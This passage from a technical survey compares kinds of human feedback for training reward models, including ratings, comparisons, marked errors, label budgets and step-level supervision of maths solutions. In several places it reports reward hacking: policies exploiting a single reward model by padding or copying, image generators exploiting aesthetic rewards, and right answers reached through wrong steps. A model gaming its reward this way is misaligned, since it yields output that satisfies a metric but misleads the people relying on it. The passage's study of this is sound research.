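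The researchers trained reward models on each kind of feedback, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Training feedback | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
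| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Winner only, as a generated verdict | 90.0 |
| Written justification, then verdict | 88.1 |

A score near 93 on a test of this size has a standard error of about half a point, so the gap between helpfulness ratings and weighted comparisons is within sampling error. The difference between weighted and unweighted comparisons is larger. The weighting multiplies the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". For a "much better" pair, a loss of 0.31 becomes 0.94. The raters had recorded the strength of their preferences in both cases, and the model did better when the training method used it.

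Written justifications had the opposite effect, even though people wrote many more words per pair. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to generate a justification followed by a verdict, and it scored 88.1, while a model trained in the same way to generate only the verdict scored 90.0. The result applies to one method and about 6,600 pairs with free-form explanations, and the researchers caution that a larger dataset or more structured explanations could change it.

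Training on up to three justifications per pair did help, raising the score from 86.1 to 88.1. Nearly all of the gain came on items that compare a good answer with a very good one. Raters who choose the same answer may give different reasons, so extra justifications can add information that extra votes mostly don't.

### Feedback from a simulator

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* covers a wider range of formats but uses no human raters. The researchers used ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and driving, in which software computes the true reward. They used those rewards, along with policies already trained to perform well, to generate ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description. One kind of description assigns a value to a group of similar situations, and the other compares two such groups.

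Each reward model learned from about 10,000 items of one type of feedback. Descriptions generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. On three tasks, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the expert ones. On others, including swimming, every type produced much worse policies than training on the true reward did.

The ranking is of little help in deciding what to ask people for. Each simulated description gave the average true reward over a cluster of situations, which no rater could report. The simulated comparisons were drawn from the same rewards but recorded only a win or a loss. The ranking also ignores effort, because every format got the same number of items even though a person could compare two clips in seconds but might need minutes to demonstrate how to walk. The study shows that reward models can learn from all six types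 when the feedback is accurate. When the researchers added errors of comparable size, learning from some types got worse than learning from others.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

So far, cheap judgments look like better value, since accuracy rarely rises as fast as price. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested when cheap labels are the better choice. They converted existing language tests, on subjects such as science and social situations, into binary classification tasks, where the model gives one of two labels. Reliable labels came from the tests' answer keys. Unreliable ones came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters, which stood in for cheap raters. Mallen and Belrose priced a reliable label at $1 and an unreliable one at $0.10. They chose these notional prices to set the ratio between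 the two; for the problems they had in mind, a real label would cost orders of magnitude more than a dollar.

They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and afterwards on the reliable ones, and tried different ways of dividing each budget between the two. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks. The last column converts their label counts into money.

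| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels, share of all labels | Cheap labels, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three budget regimes. With $64 or less, a project is in the quantity-dominant regime and should buy only cheap labels, because it cannot afford enough reliable ones to train on. Between $256 and $512, it is in the mixed regime, where cheap labels produce most of the improvement and reliable ones then add to it. From about $1,024, it is in the quality-dominant regime and should buy only reliable labels. These boundaries are approximate, and the best plan in the table at $1,025 still spends a very small share of the budget on cheap labels.

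Mallen and Belrose explain that after enough cheap labels the model stops improving, and another dollar spent on them improves it less than a dollar spent on reliable ones. This differs from what the bit count would suggest. In one of their experiments, the cheap labels were 70.2 percent accurate, which is worth 0.12 bits each. Ten of them carry 1.2 bits and cost as much as one reliable label, which carries 1 bit, so by that count cheap labels should stay slightly ahead at any budget. A likely cause of the plateau is that the small model's mistakes aren't independent. It repeatedly gets the same kinds of question wrong, and a larger model trained on its labels learns those mistakes along with the right answers.

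A project moves between regimes when its budget changes, but other things matter too:

- **Quality of the cheap labels.** When the cheap labels came from a model eight times larger, the mixed regime became less pronounced, because cheap labels alone went further.
- **Size of the model in training.** On exam questions, 1,024 reliable labels drew out most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama knew but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts. Larger models therefore reach the quality-dominant regime on smaller budgets.
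- **Choice of examples.** Buying reliable labels for the questions on which the model was least certain raised accuracy at $257 from 77 to 79 percent. The drawback is that labelling has to wait until the first stage of training is over.

The price of the cheap labels made little difference to the pattern. Adding two example questions to the prompt had a larger effect, raising accuracy at $65 from 70 to 75 percent without spending more on labels.

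The budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct answers per task from which the small model learned to label. At $1 each, those answers would have cost more than the largest budget in the table. This doesn't matter if the small model only represents careless human raters, but a developer who wanted to use such a model to produce cheap labels would have to pay for the answers.

Mallen and Belrose call their approach elicitation because the larger model had probably learned most of the answers in its original training and only needed to learn the task. A few hundred labels can be enough for that, but teaching a model something it hasn't already learned could take far more. Mallen and Belrose also expect difficulties when a model generates text instead of choosing between two labels.

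### A small human-checked set that guides machine labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried a related mixture on generated text in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million pairs of answers, most of them written and labelled by language models, from public datasets and wanted to know which labels to trust. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million more unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement.

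Their method used people for a small part of the work. Over eight rounds, fewer than 20 annotators verified the winner in selected pairs. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. In each round, the researchers

1. trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones;
2. searched the unchecked pool for pairs that resembled its mistakes, taking up to eight for each wrong prediction and fewer for each correct one, depending on its confidence;
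3. had a group of language models label those pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

Step 2 focuses labelling on cases where the reward model is wrong or uncertain, because a judgment provides the most information there. After the last round, the researchers automatically filtered the millions of remaining pairs, using one reward model trained on the human-verified pairs and another trained on the machine-labelled ones.

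To measure what the people contributed, they repeated the eight rounds without human guidance. The scores are averages over several reward model benchmarks.

| Training data after eight rounds | Discarded pairs left out | Discarded pairs added with the winner reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked pairs | 72.2 | – |
| Machine filtering without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided filtering | 79.0 | 83.0 |

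Human guidance added 4.8 points, or 8.5 with the reversed pairs. The guided process gained 4 points from reversing discarded labels, while the unguided one gained almost nothing. Reversing a label helps only if the label was wrong, so this suggests that the guided process was good at finding wrong labels. Part of the gap may come from the human-verified pairs themselves, since the guided data included them.

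How carefully people judged the answers mattered more than whether they were involved at all. In a separate test on the first round, annotators improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. They improved it by 1.1 points when they also had machine-written notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which included search and other tools. Differences between the three groups of pairs could account for up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not have come from the annotators. All three tasks produced the same kind of label, a choice between two answers, so a developer can improve this kind of feedback by letting raters check facts, without asking them to write anything.

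The paper also reports what verification cost, which developers seldom publish. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to verify, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so the true labour cost may be higher. Even at $0.70, a five-minute check would pay $8.40 an hour, well below what a specialist would charge. Liu and colleagues report fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs, but at their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, the total would be roughly 80,000 to 120,000.

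In one sample budget of $50,000, human labels cost $0.50 each and guided machine labels cost $0.05. Half the money buys 50,000 human labels, and the other half is supposed to cover 500,000 machine labels plus automatic filtering of several million more pairs at $0.01 each. But the machine labels alone use up that $25,000, so the filtering would need tens of thousands of dollars more.

### What $30,000 buys

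A similar budget can compare light and detailed feedback. Suppose a developer has $30,000 for human judgments and can generate pairs of answers for free. All the figures below are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic visible:

- Raters cost $30 an hour, or $0.50 a minute.
- A comparison takes one minute, costs $0.50 and is right 75 percent of the time.
- For a critique, the rater compares two answers and then explains what is wrong with the worse one. This takes six minutes and costs $3. Because the rater has looked more closely, the choice is right 90 percent of the time.
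- The worse answer has four sentences and one decisive fault, which is equally likely to be in any of them. The critique identifies the right sentence 75 percent of the time, and misses fall evenly on the other three.
- Either answer is equally likely to be better, and all errors are independent.

The choice of the better answer then carries 0.19 bits in a comparison and 0.53 bits in a critique. Identifying the faulty sentence among four would carry 2 bits if raters never erred. The assumed errors reduce this to 0.79 bits, because uncertainty about whether the rater is right removes 0.81 bits and uncertainty about where the fault lies if the rater is wrong removes another 0.40.

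| Plan | Judgments | Bits if training uses only the choice | Bits if it also uses the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 60,000 | 11,300 | 11,300 |
| Critiques | 10,000 | 5,300 | 13,200 |
| Half the money on each | 30,000 and 5,000 | 8,300 | 12,300 |

If the training method reduces each critique to a winner and a loser, it discards the explanations the developer paid for, and comparisons provide twice as much information as critiques. If the method can use the location of the fault, critiques provide slightly more information than comparisons. The text of a critique could provide even more, but only to a method that learns from text.

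The mixture can never come first in this table, because the count only adds bits together. Mallen and Belrose found mixtures that beat either kind of label alone because additional cheap labels eventually stopped helping. Liu and colleagues found the same because a small set of careful labels improved a large set of careless ones. The count leaves out both effects. It also makes machine labels look very attractive. At $0.05 each, half the budget would buy 300,000 of them, which at 75 percent accuracy would add 56,600 bits to the count. But when Liu and colleagues relied on machine filtering alone, eight rounds took them only 2 points past the unchecked data. A developer in their position would probably do better to spend the human half of the budget on careful judgments and use those to guide and check the machine's.

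The ranking of comparisons and critiques is also sensitive to the raters' accuracy and the time each critique takes. If the people making comparisons were right 80 percent of the time instead of 75, the 60,000 comparisons would carry 16,700 bits, more than the critiques carry even with the location included. If a critique took three minutes instead of six, the critiques would carry 26,500 bits, far more than the comparisons. Both accuracy and time can be measured cheaply in advance. A trial of 1,000 comparisons on pairs with known answers would cost $500 and would estimate the raters' accuracy to within about 3 percentage points.

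## Training on marked errors in words and sentences

In the $30,000 example, critiques carried more information than comparisons only if the training method could use the location of each fault. An error mark records that location directly. The best-known way to train on these marks is to turn them into rewards given partway through an answer.

### From marks to reward models

Wu and colleagues call their method Fine-Grained RLHF. It sorts errors into three categories and labels each at its own density, meaning the size of the piece of text that gets a label:

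- **Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text:** one label per sub-sentence, the stretch between commas or semicolons.
- **False or unverifiable facts:** one label per sentence.
- **Missing information:** one label for the whole answer.

These sizes were chosen because two workers seldom marked exactly the same words but agreed on 83 percent of sub-sentences and 92 percent of sentences. Workers could highlight any stretch of text, and software converted the highlights into labels. Workers checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant.

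Each category has its own reward model. The relevance model takes the question and answer as input and scores each sub-sentence +1 for "no error" or −1 for "error". The factuality model does the same for each sentence, but its input also includes the source passages that the answer should be based on.

The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. Wu and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers, using workers' corrected answers as the standard for completeness instead of asking workers to compare the pairs. They sampled four new answers to each question and ranked them by how closely the source sentences each answer drew on matched those behind the worker's corrected answer.

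### When each reward arrives

The policy receives the following reward for each token:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_kj) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log(P(a_t) / P_start(a_t))

Here a_t is the token at position t, x is the question and y is the answer. R_k(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives to piece j, w_k is the weight of that model, and T_kj is the position of the piece's last token. The term 1(t = T_kj) equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each score counts only at the end of its piece. The final term is the usual per-token penalty for moving away from the starting model.

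The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The table applies them to answer A about the atmosphere, rewritten with one claim per sentence. It leaves out the penalty and assumes that the reward models judge correctly, that the source passages support the sentence about gravity, and that the completeness score is −1.

| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward at the last token |
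|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's gravity holds the atmosphere in place. | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.2 |
| Dry air is about 78 percent nitrogen. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| It is about 21 percent oxygen. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| The third most common gas is carbon dioxide. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The sentences about nitrogen and oxygen now earn their own reward instead of sharing a single score with the false one.

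The remark about gravity still earns 0.2 because it is true, so these weights slightly reward the policy for adding short, accurate padding. The density of the rewards also matters, because if the claims about nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide shared a sentence, as they did in the original wording, the factuality model would give the whole sentence −1, including the correct percentages.

PPO also assigns credit for each reward to earlier tokens. It trains a value model to predict the reward still to come, and credits each token with later differences between the actual and predicted reward. Differences further from the token count for less. The best setting for Fine-Grained RLHF discounted them by 5 percent per token, so a difference 50 tokens away counts at 8 percent of its size if no other discounting applies. The best setting for training on comparisons was 1 percent per token, so the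 same difference counts at 61 percent. When the only reward from the reward model comes at the end, credit has to extend back over many tokens, so a mistake in the last sentence also substantially lowers the credit given to the first.

### The same reward in smaller instalments

Wu and colleagues tested the timing of rewards almost in isolation in an experiment on toxic language. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with rewards from Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on millions of human labels. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence.

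Suppose the toxicity score is 0.1 after one sentence, 0.6 after two and 0.6 after three. If it started at 0, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0, which add up to −0.6. A single reward for the whole text would be 0.4. The two totals differ by the same constant for any text, so the same outputs score highest under both. But the sentence rewards assign most of the penalty to the second sentence.

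| Policy | Toxicity (worst of four outputs) | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity also fell faster during training when rewards came after each sentence. The outputs were at most 48 tokens long, so the timing of rewards mattered even over a few sentences.

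No one marked errors by hand for this experiment. The extra detail came from running the same detector several times per text, which takes computing time but no human labour. The detector supplied both the reward and the toxicity score, so some of the improvement may be over-optimization. The two versions also used different penalties (β was 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards), which the researchers chose to make fluency similar.

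### Results on long answers

The main experiment used human marks on answers to ambiguous questions, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the year Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large, a small language model by current standards, on 1,000 answers written by people. They then used it to generate one answer to each of about 2,800 other questions for workers to mark. For comparison, the same workers judged four answers to each question in all six possible pairs.

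Both tasks took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, or roughly $4,700 for each set of training labels. Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback costs no more than comparisons, which is true per question. But in those six minutes, an annotator either marked and rewrote one answer or made six comparisons, the same ratio as in the $30,000 example. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

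The workers then evaluated answers to 200 new questions. Fine-Grained RLHF produced fewer errors of fact and relevance than either the starting model or RLHF with comparisons, though its relevance stayed close to the starting model's. Training on comparisons also reduced factual errors, but it made answers more irrelevant or repetitive than the starting model's. As measured by the reward models, the share of sentences without factual errors was 75 percent for the starting model, 78 percent after training on comparisons and 82 percent after Fine-Grained RLHF. This measure favours Fine-Grained RLHF, which used the same reward models in training.

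Workers judged the Fine-Grained RLHF model's answers more complete than the comparison-trained model's in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent, with ties in the rest. They preferred its answers overall in 30.5 percent of cases and the other model's in 24.5 percent. That difference, 61 answers against 49, could easily be due to chance. Training on marked errors therefore reduced the kinds of error that workers had marked, but there is only weak evidence that people preferred the answers overall.

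The comparison-trained model was also a weak baseline. Its reward model picked the answer people preferred only 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The completeness model picked the more complete answer 70.9 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that overall quality is harder to judge than a single kind of error. They may be right, but a better reward model trained on comparisons might have closed some of the gap.

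The factuality model classified 77.8 percent of sentences correctly, but a model that never reported an error would have scored close to 68 percent, because about two thirds of the labelled sentences had no factual error. The relevance model classified 69.6 percent of sub-sentences correctly, and its mistakes mostly involved background information that some workers considered useful and others did not.

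### Rewards that pull against each other

Separate reward models let a developer decide how much each kind of error matters. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance, with these results:

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
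| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

The sentence about gravity helps explain the change in length. Its reward is 0.1 when relevance has a weight of 0.4 and 0.3 when the weight is 0.2, so lowering the weight increases the reward for true but irrelevant sentences. These sentences also raise the share of factual ones, because the model often copies them from the source passages. Part of the "most factual" setting's score may therefore come from irrelevant sentences.

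Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance model, answers grew to an average length of 179 and copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality model, answers became short, direct and often wrong. When asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, this version answered $2 billion, which in the source passage was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation to victims. Each reward model was easy to exploit on its own, and the others limited the damage.

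Someone still has to choose the error categories, their densities and their weights, which Wu and colleagues admit takes considerable manual work for each new task. When raters compare outputs instead, they weigh the faults themselves and don't have to name them.

### Marking an error or correcting it

Wu and colleagues' workers both marked and rewrote each answer, so their experiment can't show which was the better use of a rater's time. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) separated the two tasks. Ten German speakers, most of them translation students, worked on German machine translations of English talks. Each person marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

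Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and needed 0.6 clicks or keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. These savings, a factor of 5 in time and 20 in clicks and keystrokes, are much smaller than the several orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's conclusion.

People changed more when they corrected translations than when they only marked the errors. They marked nothing in 26 percent of the sentences they were asked to mark, but left fewer than 1 percent unchanged when asked to correct. In one example, the machine translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald", where only "dicker" is wrong, because a thick forest is "dicht" in German. The person correcting it fixed that word but also replaced "Es war" with a wordier phrase. Marking leaves less room for such changes, but people can't mark a missing word, and the interface had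 no way to show that words were in the wrong order. When participants could choose, they marked 62 percent of the time, although six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting.

Kreutzer and colleagues trained the translation model on the marks without a reward model or PPO. Each word of the machine's own translation gets a weight, and training maximizes

Σ weight × log P(word)

The best weights were 0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. In the forest example, training makes "Es", "war", "ein" and "Wald" more likely and "dicker" less likely, but the marks don't provide a replacement for "dicker". A correction provides one, and the model trains on the corrected sentence.

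The table shows how well the retrained models did on new sentences. Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into a reference translation, divided by the reference's length. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference.

| Training data | TER (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.6 | 23.9 |
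| 1,035 corrected sentences | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 |
| 1,042 marked sentences | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| The same sentences, marked at random | 58.1 | 24.1 |
| Human marks, reduced to one weight per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 |

A fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as all the marks, so marking did better on both measures for the same effort. This matters only when there are enough sentences to judge. In tests on smaller samples, marking became more efficient after about five and a half hours of work.

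The last two rows show where the improvement came from. Training with randomly placed marks lowered TER by 0.5, so training on the talks helped in itself. Information about how much of each sentence was wrong lowered it by another 0.5, and information about which words were wrong lowered it by only 0.2. Most of the useful information in the marks could therefore have come from a score for each sentence. However, comparing outputs with a single reference translation may miss small repairs. In a small human evaluation of the translations that differed between models, raters preferred the mark-trained model's version 43 percent of the time and the starting model's 36 percent. For the correction-trained model, the figures were 49 and 35 percent.

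A negative weight is important to this method. With a weight of 0 for marked words, the model ignores its mistakes instead of learning to avoid them, and TER was slightly worse at 57.5. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the same limitation in training for coding agents, which are models that write and test programs over many steps. It uses human feedback to label each token as positive, neutral or negative. Training that only reweights the tokens can't explicitly push the agent away from bad behaviour, so the paper adds a loss for whole spans, based on

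reward of a span = Σ log(P(token) / P_start(token)), summed over its tokens

If training halves the probability of each token in a four-token span, the span's reward is 4 × log(0.5), or about −2.8. The loss pushes the reward above a reference point for good spans and below it for bad ones. This method doesn't need a separate reward model because it calculates the reward from the policy's own probabilities.

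### Marks inside a prompt

A developer can also show the marks to a language model and ask for a better version, without changing the model itself. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) tried this on software documentation. Professional translators marked wrong words in German translations by Llama 13B. The model then received each marked translation with five similar examples that already had corrections. One example corrected the German for "environment variable" from "Umweltvariable", which suggests ecology, to "Umgebungsvariable".

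When the researchers asked Llama for corrections without showing it the marks, it changed only 7 percent of the words that the translators had marked. When they showed it the marks, it changed 15 percent. Three of the researchers checked 100 sentences and found that the corrections were right in 67 percent of them with marks and 32 percent without. They had picked the sentences with the most changes to marked words, so these rates don't describe the whole test set.

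GPT-3.5, a larger model, changed 77 percent of the marked words when prompted without the marks and 78 percent with them. The marks were more useful for showing it which words to leave alone, reducing its changes to unmarked words from 16 to 14 percent. For both models, adding marks to the request for corrections raised BLEU by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

A model may need training to use marked errors. In *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, Ki and Carpuat (2024) gave Llama 2 models translations in which people had marked the errors and labeled each one's type and severity. Without extra training, the models improved the translations about as much with these marks as with a prompt that only asked for a better version. They then fine-tuned the models on marked translations and corrected versions. These models beat models fine-tuned with the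 general request by 4 to 7 BLEU points, depending on the language pair and the mix of training data.

People usually judged the results better than the original translations, but in about 40 of the 150 Russian comparisons they did not. The fine-tuned models also rewrote text outside the marks to make it sound more natural, and some Russian annotators complained that this lost nuances of the source.

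With either approach, someone has to mark each new translation. The marks improve the translation being rated, while training on marks is supposed to prevent the same error in later translations.

### Marks that guide a rewrite

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) turned annotators' marks into training data. Four annotators read pairs of long answers by Llama 3.1 8B, highlighted the parts they liked or disliked, ticked boxes to say why, and picked the better answer. The researchers then prompted Llama to rewrite the disliked parts one at a time. An answer with three disliked parts becomes a chain of four versions, and each neighbouring pair is a comparison that the model can learn from with a relative of DPO.

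The annotators disliked 4.7 parts per answer on average, so 277 answers produced 1,303 such pairs. Four people then compared outputs from the trained models on 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings:

| Training data | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1383 |
| Annotators' comparisons of two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 1525 |
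| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| 277 neighbouring pairs from the chains | 1620 |
| All 1,303 neighbouring pairs | 1634 |

The model trained on rewrites (last row) scored 169 points higher than the one trained on the annotators' comparisons, which means people would prefer it about 73 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, or roughly 51 to 81 percent. Using all the steps instead of only the first and last versions made no clear difference. The important change was comparing an answer with its repaired version instead of comparing two unrelated answers.

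Annotators took 455 seconds per pair when they highlighted text and 419 seconds when they only made a comparison. In the extra 36 seconds, they added about ten highlights and 40 ticked boxes, which is possible only if highlighting replaced some of the thought that a comparison normally needs. The highlights were also long, about 80 words each, so the task was closer to grading paragraphs than marking words.

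Nobody checked whether each rewrite was an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that versions in the middle of a chain may be worse than the original because their style is inconsistent. Training with standard DPO sometimes failed completely on these near-identical pairs. The method also requires a model that can fix its own text once someone points to the problem, which Llama 13B often failed to do in the translation study.

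Other projects also have a model do the marking. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o picks up to two good and two poor phrases in each summary and explains its choices. The paper's results show how a model can learn from marked phrases, but not what human marks would add.

### When more detail made predictions worse

The main evidence against detailed feedback comes from research on images. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 images that two generators had made from written prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 on how well it would suit a purpose such as a phone background or a T-shirt, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score.

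They trained one reward model to predict that score directly from the image and its prompt. The detailed reward model first predicted up to 12 attributes, eight about the image (such as distorted, bright or funny) and four about whether its objects, actions, descriptions and relations matched the prompt. It then combined the attributes into an overall score using a weighted sum.

With the same number of training images, the direct model predicted the human ratings of new images better. Its lead was larger at equal cost, because Collins and colleagues assumed that an attribute label costs as much as an overall rating. If each image needs 12 attribute labels and an overall rating, 1,300 labels cover only 100 images, whereas buying only overall ratings would cover 1,300.

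That assumption overstated how long the detailed labels take. In a later part of the study, people took 53 seconds to choose the better of two images overall but an average of 23 seconds per attribute. Judging all eight image attributes would therefore take about 3.5 times as long as an overall choice, not eight times. Correcting the assumption wouldn't have put the detailed model ahead, though, since it also lost when labeling time was ignored.

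The difference almost disappeared when people compared the images that each reward model scored highest in a newly generated set. People preferred the direct model's choice 25.6 percent of the time and the detailed model's choice 24.9 percent of the time, and were unsure in the remaining cases, about half.

In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with a decision tree that labeled each image good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. When they trained a detailed model on exactly the three attributes they knew determined the label, it beat a model trained only on the labels. Adding the other five image attributes helped little, and training on those five alone made predictions much worse.

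Automated systems supplied the detailed labels in both experiments. A vision-language model called PaLI scored the image attributes, and a question-answering system checked whether the image matched the prompt. The first experiment therefore compared people's overall ratings with a machine's attribute labels. If PaLI scores "captivating" differently from how most people would, its labels add noise, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of human attribute labels. In the second experiment, PaLI's scores also determined the right answer, so its labels couldn't be wrong.

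The two-stage design also limited the detailed model, because its final score can depend only on the 12 attributes, whereas the direct model can use the whole image. If a rater dislikes a picture because the owl has three wings, and no attribute captures that, the detailed model can't learn to penalize it. Wu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by setting the weights themselves and not requiring their reward models to reproduce an overall verdict.

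The study shows that a developer can pay for feedback on many attributes and end up with a worse reward model, but it doesn't show that detailed human feedback is worth less than a human score. The danger is greatest when nobody knows what people's preferences depend on. One way to find out is to ask raters to mark whatever bothers them, as CH-Wang and colleagues did before they settled on a list of categories.

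### Marked regions in images

Attribute scores describe a whole image, but people can also mark where an image is wrong. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning image generators region by region, describes an earlier dataset called RichHF that records unsatisfactory regions of an image and the words in the prompt that the image failed to show. Marking words lets raters record omissions. If the prompt asks for an owl and the image doesn't include one, they can mark the word "owl".

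*ImageDoctor* (2025) uses human marks to train an evaluator instead of a generator. The evaluator draws boxes around flaws, produces a heatmap of problem areas and scores the image. It receives more reward when its boxes cover the regions that people marked but little of the unflawed area around them, and when its heatmap and scores match the human ones. An evaluator that learned to do this well could mark new images without further human work.

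*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested reward models for beauty, human preference and match with the prompt, and found that all of them overlooked visual artifacts. Generators trained on these rewards kept producing artifacts. Adding a reward model designed to detect artifacts made them less common. That model was trained with limited supervision, not on regions marked by people, so the result is stronger evidence for naming the fault than for having people mark its location.

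## Judging each reasoning step or only the final answer

Outcome supervision gives each solution one label, based only on its final answer, while process supervision labels every step. A written solution to a maths problem already comes in steps, so a rater can judge each one without deciding where an error begins and ends. This still takes far more work than checking the final answer, which a program can do when the correct answer is known.

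### A right answer from wrong steps

Julia's boat has a leak and takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet she rows. She covers 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. By the time she lands, the boat has taken on 16 litres. Solution 1 below is invented. Solution 2 is shortened from a real model's output in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022).

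| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 20 / 16 = 1.25 feet per second | 20 / 16 = 1.25 feet per second |
| Step 2 | 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet to shore | 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet to shore |
| Step 3 | 10 / 2 = 5 litres per foot | 2 / 10 = 0.2 litres per 10 feet |
| Step 4 | 80 × 5 = 400 litres | 80 × 0.2 = 1.6 litres |
| Final answer | 400 | 16 |
| Outcome label | Wrong | Right |
| Step labels | Right, right, wrong | Right, right, wrong |

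In solution 2, the boat takes on 0.2 litres per foot, not per 10 feet. The multiplication in step 4 is also wrong, but the model still answered 16. Outcome supervision rewards this solution in full, so training makes its false steps more likely along with its true ones. Outcome supervision also marks solution 1 as wrong without indicating that steps 1 and 2 are correct. A rater who judges steps would give both solutions the same labels and could stop at step 3, because the later steps build on a mistake.

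Developers can train a reward model on either kind of label. An outcome reward model estimates whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model estimates whether each step is right.

### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared supervising each reasoning step with supervising only the final answer, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They tested 91 candidate raters and accepted 21, each of whom had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four trial solutions. The raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. At first the researchers also asked for a corrected version of that step, but found this task hard to explain precisely.

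To focus on difficult cases, the researchers had people label three solutions to each problem on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After discarding about a fifth of the data, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Outcome labels needed no raters, so the outcome reward model could learn from 96 solutions per problem. Because there were so few step labels, the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model.

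The table shows error rates when the model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and a majority vote or a reward model guided the choice among them. The last column covers only solutions with the right final answer.

| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
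| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

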